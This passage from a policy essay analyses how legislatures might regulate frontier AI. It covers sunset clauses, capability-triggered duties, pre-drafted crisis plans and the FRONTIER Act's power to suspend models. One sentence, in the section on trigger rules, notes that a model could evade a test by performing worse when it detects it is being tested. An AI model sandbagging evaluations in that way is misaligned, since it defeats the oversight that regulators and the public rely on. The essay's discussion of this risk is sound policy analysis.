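The evidence is much weaker for rules on frontier models. Voters had almost no voting records to judge. The House never voted on the FRONTIER Act, and it voted on the ban on state AI laws only as part of a much larger bill. All but one senator voted to delete that ban, so that vote barely distinguished them. Few voters could have known that their representative opposed outside audits or incident reports. In Manhattan, where AI safety was central to one campaign, the candidate who championed it lost by about four points to another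 who also wanted to restrict the industry.

Politicians may still act as if opposing regulation loses votes. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money, according to a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit. He has an interest in members believing this, but candidates are also reaching that conclusion. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Bores calls an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign". In the earlier example of a company or politician deciding whether to fight a bill, the expected gain was only a few units, so even a small, certain loss of votes could make fighting it a mistake.

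The industry's money can also influence policy without winning elections. A member of Congress may avoid attack advertisements by staying quiet about AI, and election results would not show this. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the vote that AI regulation still needs 60 votes in the Senate. A committee that has helped elect 41 members may need only a few of them to delay or weaken a bill.

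A recorded vote on the FRONTIER Act would allow a better test. Researchers could compare members of the same party in similar districts who voted differently, and see who gained or lost support in 2028. They would need to account for members choosing their votes with their districts in mind, and could check the result with survey experiments. If opponents of the bill did no worse than its supporters, the anger of 2026 was mostly about electricity, water and land.

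## Legal designs for acting quickly without haste

After a serious AI incident, legislators will want to show voters that they have acted, and past laws suggest they may skip hearings and final checks to do so. Some legal designs postpone that work to a fixed later date. Others require it before a crisis, so that officials only have to apply a decision already thought through.

### Laws that expire

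A sunset clause, or expiry date, is mainly meant to reduce lock-in. Critics of a permanent law must get a repeal past every veto point to remove it, whereas supporters of a law with a sunset clause must get a renewal past those same points to keep it.

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues that legislators should normally prefer temporary laws when responding to a newly recognised risk. Legislators know little about such a risk at first, and they can learn from the law's early years before they commit themselves. The public may also overestimate a danger just after a shock and judge it more calmly by the time the law expires. Temporary laws have drawbacks, since legislators have to debate the subject again and interest groups get another chance to lobby.

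The USA PATRIOT Act is the best-known test of this idea. Within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, Attorney General John Ashcroft asked Congress for broad new surveillance powers. The House Judiciary Committee amended his proposal and approved it by 36 votes to 0 on 3 October. House leaders replaced the committee's text overnight before the floor vote on 12 October, and members complained that they had no time to read the new version. The House passed the final bill on 24 October by 357 votes to 66, and the Senate passed it the next day by 98 to 1. President Bush signed it on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks.

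The administration wanted permanent powers, but sceptics in both parties, including the Republican majority leader Dick Armey, insisted on a sunset clause under which 16 surveillance provisions would expire at the end of 2005. That December, senators blocked a renewal because they wanted stronger privacy protections, and Congress passed two short extensions while it negotiated. In March 2006 it made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. It set a new expiry date for the other two, which let investigators follow a suspect from phone to phone and demand business records. Congress also let companies challenge a demand for records in court, and ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit how the government used the power.

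Congress kept extending these two provisions, along with a related one from 2004. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the government was using the business-records provision to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. An independent federal board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which this programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The three provisions expired on 1 June 2015, and a day later Congress restored them without the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, when Congress could not agree on another renewal.

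Many of the 14 provisions may have deserved to become permanent, so the renewal rate alone does not show that the sunset clause failed. The clause also gave the sceptics enough bargaining power to win the audits and the right to go to court. But most of the public did not know how the government was using the business-records power when Congress extended it in 2011. Bulk collection ended only after a leak, although the approaching 2015 expiry date then forced Congress to act on what it had learned.

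A sunset clause improves a law only if legislators can tell good provisions from bad ones when the law comes up for renewal. If they renew 90% of provisions regardless of quality, the clause removes a tenth of the good provisions and a tenth of the bad ones. Legislators would choose better if they had an independent evaluation, published several months before the deadline, and voted separately on each main provision.

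Other temporary laws have been extended or allowed to expire. Britain passed a temporary anti-terrorism act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, then kept renewing and replacing it until it passed a permanent law in 2000. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so its opponents never had to win a vote to repeal it.

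In the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, the freeze on state AI laws would have expired unless Congress renewed it, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The developers' main duties would have expired in the same way. Companies would have wanted to renew the freeze and safety groups the duties, so both would have had a reason to negotiate again. The July bill dropped both expiry dates.

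### Rules that wait for a capability

A trigger rule requires a developer to take a specified action if a specified event occurs. Legislators choose the action in advance, so they can draft the rule without the pressure of a crisis. Companies don't have to act until the event occurs, so they avoid the full cost of guarding against a danger that never appears. *Radical Optionality* recommends trigger rules as one way to avoid fixing detailed duties too early.

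An invented rule on cyberattacks could have four parts:

- Capability: the model can take over a water utility's control software without expert help.
- Test: an approved outside laboratory lets the model attack 20 sealed copies of such software, which the developer has never seen, once each. Five successful takeovers trigger the rule.
- Duty: the developer may not release the model until the laboratory repeats the test with the model's safeguards switched on and sees at most one success.
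- Who decides: the laboratory reports the score, and the regulator has two days to confirm that it followed the procedure. The developer can appeal to a technical panel, but may not release the model in the meantime.

If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time would trigger the rule in about 4% of tests, and one that succeeds 40% of the time would trigger it in about 95%. A model that succeeds 25% of the time would trigger it in about 59%, so results near the threshold depend heavily on luck. It also matters who runs the test, because a developer that could run it three times and report only the lowest score would raise the 40% model's chance of escaping the rule from about 5% to about 15%.

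The rule could miss a model that performs worse when it detects that it is being tested, or one that is dangerous in a way nobody thought to test, and better statistics would not fix either problem. Legislators also need to decide what happens when officials miss a deadline. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026 would have the NSA review certain models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government did not finish in time, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The drug law of 1938 had a similar default. Such a default protects companies from endless delay, but the later studies of drug approvals suggest that reviewers make more mistakes when a deadline is close.

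AI companies already write trigger rules for themselves, usually called frontier safety policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) proposes that Chinese regulators make such policies compulsory. China's emergency law divides disaster response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. For prevention, developers would announce which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do at each threshold. For monitoring, they would repeat the tests at set intervals. The paper compares these measures to building codes for fire resistance, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes.

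China already has some elements of a trigger-based system. Its 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies define four levels of severity, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has proposed "yellow lines" that call for more caution and "red lines" that could halt a model's development or release. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the country's existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They also point to similar policies in Europe and the United States. Under the EU's code of practice, for instance, developers are asked to define at least one level of capability that no current model has reached and estimate when they will reach it, which gives officials time to plan. This agreement between governments shows that trigger rules are politically acceptable, but not that they prevent disasters, since no published comparison shows that developers with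 such policies have fewer serious incidents.

A company can easily withdraw a trigger it sets for itself, as Anthropic did. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards in place. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) report that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

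The original pledge depended on the model and its safeguards, which Anthropic could control. The new condition also depends on how far behind Anthropic's competitors are. The change is reasonable in that a pause by one careful company may let a less careful one overtake it. But competition is strongest when several companies are close to the same dangerous capability, which is also when a pause would matter most, so a pledge that a company can cancel under those conditions gives the public little protection.

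California's SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic rewrote its policy, but the law lets developers decide what their safety frameworks say and change them if they publish their reasons. A statute that set the trigger and the duty would bind all American developers, so obeying it would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. It would not bind developers in China, and it would be harder to correct if the trigger proved wrong.

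### Plans written before a crisis

A government can also prepare its response before an incident. In their Chatham House report, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" international agreements, which diplomats would draft now and governments could adopt after an incident. The drafters would settle the scope, main obligations and method of enforcement, and divide the rest into modules so that governments could choose the parts that fitted the incident. Existing institutions would do the monitoring where possible, because a new one would take too long to build.

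The report's example is an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. The United States had a full draft years before countries adopted the agreement in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. The draft made the last stage faster, but its supporters still had to wait for the political will to adopt it. No sudden disaster brought the countries together, so the case provides little evidence of how well such a draft would work in an emergency.

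Wilkinson and colleagues also want to give formal crisis duties to the public institutes that test AI models, which are now mostly advisory. Governments would create domestic powers that take effect automatically when a predefined trigger occurs. Officials could then demand data from companies or temporarily restrict a system, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. The chain of command would be settled in advance, whereas American officials improvised theirs in June 2026. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest emergency lines between rival governments, like the one Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed one with China in October, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

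Some people who work on AI safety want a plan for the day after a "warning shot", an AI disaster that does serious harm but that society survives. For example, a model might release a synthetic virus that kills hundreds of people, or shut down the internet. These people fear that politicians would respond with a measure that sounds strict but does harm, such as limiting the release of models while leaving companies free to train more powerful ones.

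Even this example is disputed. Limiting releases would reduce the income companies can spend on training, which might slow dangerous research. But outsiders would know less about what the models can do, and society would lose the chance to learn from the failures of weaker ones. Experts could examine this disagreement now, while there is time to collect evidence, but legislators could hardly settle it in the week after a disaster. Nobody has yet tried a playbook in a real AI emergency, but a useful one would list the measures that suit each kind of incident, supply draft text and name the officials responsible.

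### Building capacity first

Officials may also act hastily because they don't know enough to make a good decision quickly. To address this, *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on their ability to regulate later. Governments would hire technical staff, test models, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report on risks. They would also let agencies update legal definitions, since a new statute can take many months.

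The essay illustrates the last point with SB 1047's cost threshold of $100 million. A few months after the bill was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. The final run is only part of a model's cost, so the figures are not fully comparable, but they show how quickly a fixed threshold can become a poor guide to capability.

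Winter and Bullock argue that information-gathering would place very little burden on companies. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. Preparing the information would take more work than sending it, but the burden would still be much smaller than that of a licence.

The case for unlimited spending is weaker. According to the essay, even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost, because so much depends on managing AI well. But supporters of almost any programme could make that argument, so it does not help a government choose between programmes. Skilled people are also scarce, and private companies can pay them many times a government salary. The essay's proposed reserve of private experts, whom the government could call in during an emergency, would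 cost less than hiring them all permanently, though officials would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

Such capacity could have helped in the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5. A government team that already had test results for other models could have checked the company's claims about those models sooner. If the team's findings had instead confirmed the administration's fears, officials could have defended the suspension with better evidence.

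### An emergency power with limits

The July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would create a standing power to suspend a dangerous model. It sets out much of the procedure that was missing in June.

| | Export order of June 2026 | Order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hours of talks, by the administration's account; 90 minutes, by Anthropic's | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Commerce Secretary explains in writing why there is no time |
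| Evidence | Spoken, with no specifics in the letter | A preliminary basis at first; written facts and reasons for a final order |
| Review | One customer sued, but no court ruled | A hearing and decision within 30 days of the developer's request; courts can review final orders |
| Expiry | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable |
| Way out | Negotiated afterwards | The order must state the conditions for lifting it |

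The Secretary could issue an order restricting a single use of a model, or one group of users, instead of shutting the whole model down. If a developer applied to have the order lifted, the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. Licensed outside assessors would also have continuing access to the largest developers' records. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, so the government would not have to depend on a phone call from another company.

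The bill's definition of danger would rule out some orders. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, a model that helps people build cyberweapons, for example, would qualify only if that help were unavailable elsewhere. If Anthropic is right that other public models could match what Amazon got from Fable, those results alone would not have justified a suspension under the bill.

But the bill gives a developer less protection in the first weeks than the table suggests. If the Secretary issues a provisional order on day 0 and the developer asks for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed, the decision might not come until day 40. Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts can review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The Fable suspension lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have begun and ended before any hearing or ordinary court review.

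The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, although Congress would receive a copy of each within three days. Outsiders might therefore know very little when officials are most likely to make a mistake. Congress could require a short public summary within a week that leaves out any details that might help an attacker.

### If a president abuses the power

Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because a president could use them against political enemies. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials tried to punish the company over a contract by using or threatening measures that might be valuable in a real emergency. The history of the National Emergencies Act of 1976 supports their concern. Under the Act, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal requires only a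 brief notice. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

The FRONTIER Act would make orders harder to renew, since each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts, which the developer could challenge in court. But the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, and judges could overturn an order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Congress could cap the total length at, say, 180 days, after which only a new statute could keep the model offline.

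The president would have an emergency power even if Congress refused to create one, since the administration found one in export law in June 2026. The FRONTIER Act would allow federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own procedure. An administration could still give a different reason, such as foreign access, and use export law again. To prevent that, Congress would have to amend the export law too.

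### If the plan fits the wrong crisis

The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, having planned mainly for influenza. Plans for AI incidents could fail in the same way, since the next incident may involve a capability that no current model has.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not fit the incident its sponsors cited, the attack on Hugging Face. The bill counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing, and it covers only systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor, wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year, but applying its text to the attack would have taken only a few hours and exposed the problem.

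Drafters can run the same check on imagined incidents by writing ten very different ones, asking people who did not draft the plan to apply it, and recording where it fails. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend scenario exercises partly because they give officials practice in working together. Some preparation is useful whatever happens, such as a list of people to call, a laboratory with security clearances, or a procedure for hearing a company within a day. The detailed restrictions are more likely to be wrong, so they most need an expiry date.

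### If companies cannot plan

A company that spends $12 million on a compliance system and uses it for ten years pays $1.2 million a year. If the law expires after three years and the system becomes useless, the yearly cost rises to $4 million. American companies faced similar uncertainty about how long the research tax credit would last. Congress created it as a temporary measure in 1981 and extended it 16 times, sometimes after it had lapsed, before making it permanent in 2015.

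Sunset clauses therefore suit duties like incident reporting, which a company can stop without losing much, better than duties that require a secure data centre, whose cost is hard to recover. Congress could give expensive duties a longer term and decide a year before they expire whether to renew them. Permanent laws are not always more predictable than temporary ones. European legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties six days before they were due to begin.

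An emergency order may cut a business off overnight from a model it depends on. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern about the AI Kill Switch Act. Published criteria for such orders would help businesses judge which models are at risk, and an order limited to one dangerous use would let a hospital keep using a model for its records. The hospital would still need a second model or a manual procedure ready, because even a careful order can take effect suddenly.
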